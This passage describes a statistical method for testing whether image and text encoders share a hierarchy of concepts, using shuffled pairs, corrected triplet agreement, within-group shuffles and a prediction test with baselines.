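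6. Shuffle the pairs 199 times and repeat every comparison, including any search for the best layer or level.
7. Compare two image encoders and two text encoders in the same way, to see how much agreement is realistic within one modality.

Corresponding leaves in the trees have to represent the same thing. If the word "jaguar" is paired with a photograph of the animal, the text tree may put the word with the vehicles while the image tree puts the photograph with the animals. A caption such as "a jaguar resting in a tree" removes the ambiguity.

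Shuffling the pairs is the same as shuffling the leaf labels on one tree. It keeps the shapes of both trees and breaks only the connection between them, so it avoids the problem with comparing edit distances to random trees. Suppose triplet agreement is 0.50 for the real pairs and the 95th percentile for shuffled pairs is 0.35. The corrected score is (0.50 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 0.23. Two image encoders with an agreement of 0.75 would score 0.62 on the same scale, so the score between the image and text trees is a little over a third of the score between the two image encoders.

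A second shuffle can separate broad agreement from detailed agreement. It involves cutting the text tree into, say, 20 groups and shuffling captions only within each group. Each group keeps the same members, so every comparison at that level and above stays the same. Any drop in agreement must come from the branches below.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Real pairs agree no better than fully shuffled pairs | No evidence of a shared hierarchy |
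| Real pairs beat full shuffles but not shuffles within groups | Shared broad groups, with no evidence of shared detail |
| Real pairs beat both, but fall well below pairs of encoders from one modality | A partly shared hierarchy, including some detail |
| Real pairs beat both and come close to pairs of encoders from one modality | Largely the same hierarchy in both modalities |

A test of prediction uses the text tree to guess which of three photographs the image encoder places farthest from the other two, on pairs that were not used to choose the settings. Two baselines make the same guesses, one from a single cut of the text tree and the other from the tree with its leaves shuffled. If the single cut does as well as the full tree, the text predicts groups of images but its hierarchy adds nothing. The test is also worth repeating with an untrained image encoder. If the text tree predicts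 that encoder's distances equally well, the result reflects visual similarity that was present before training.
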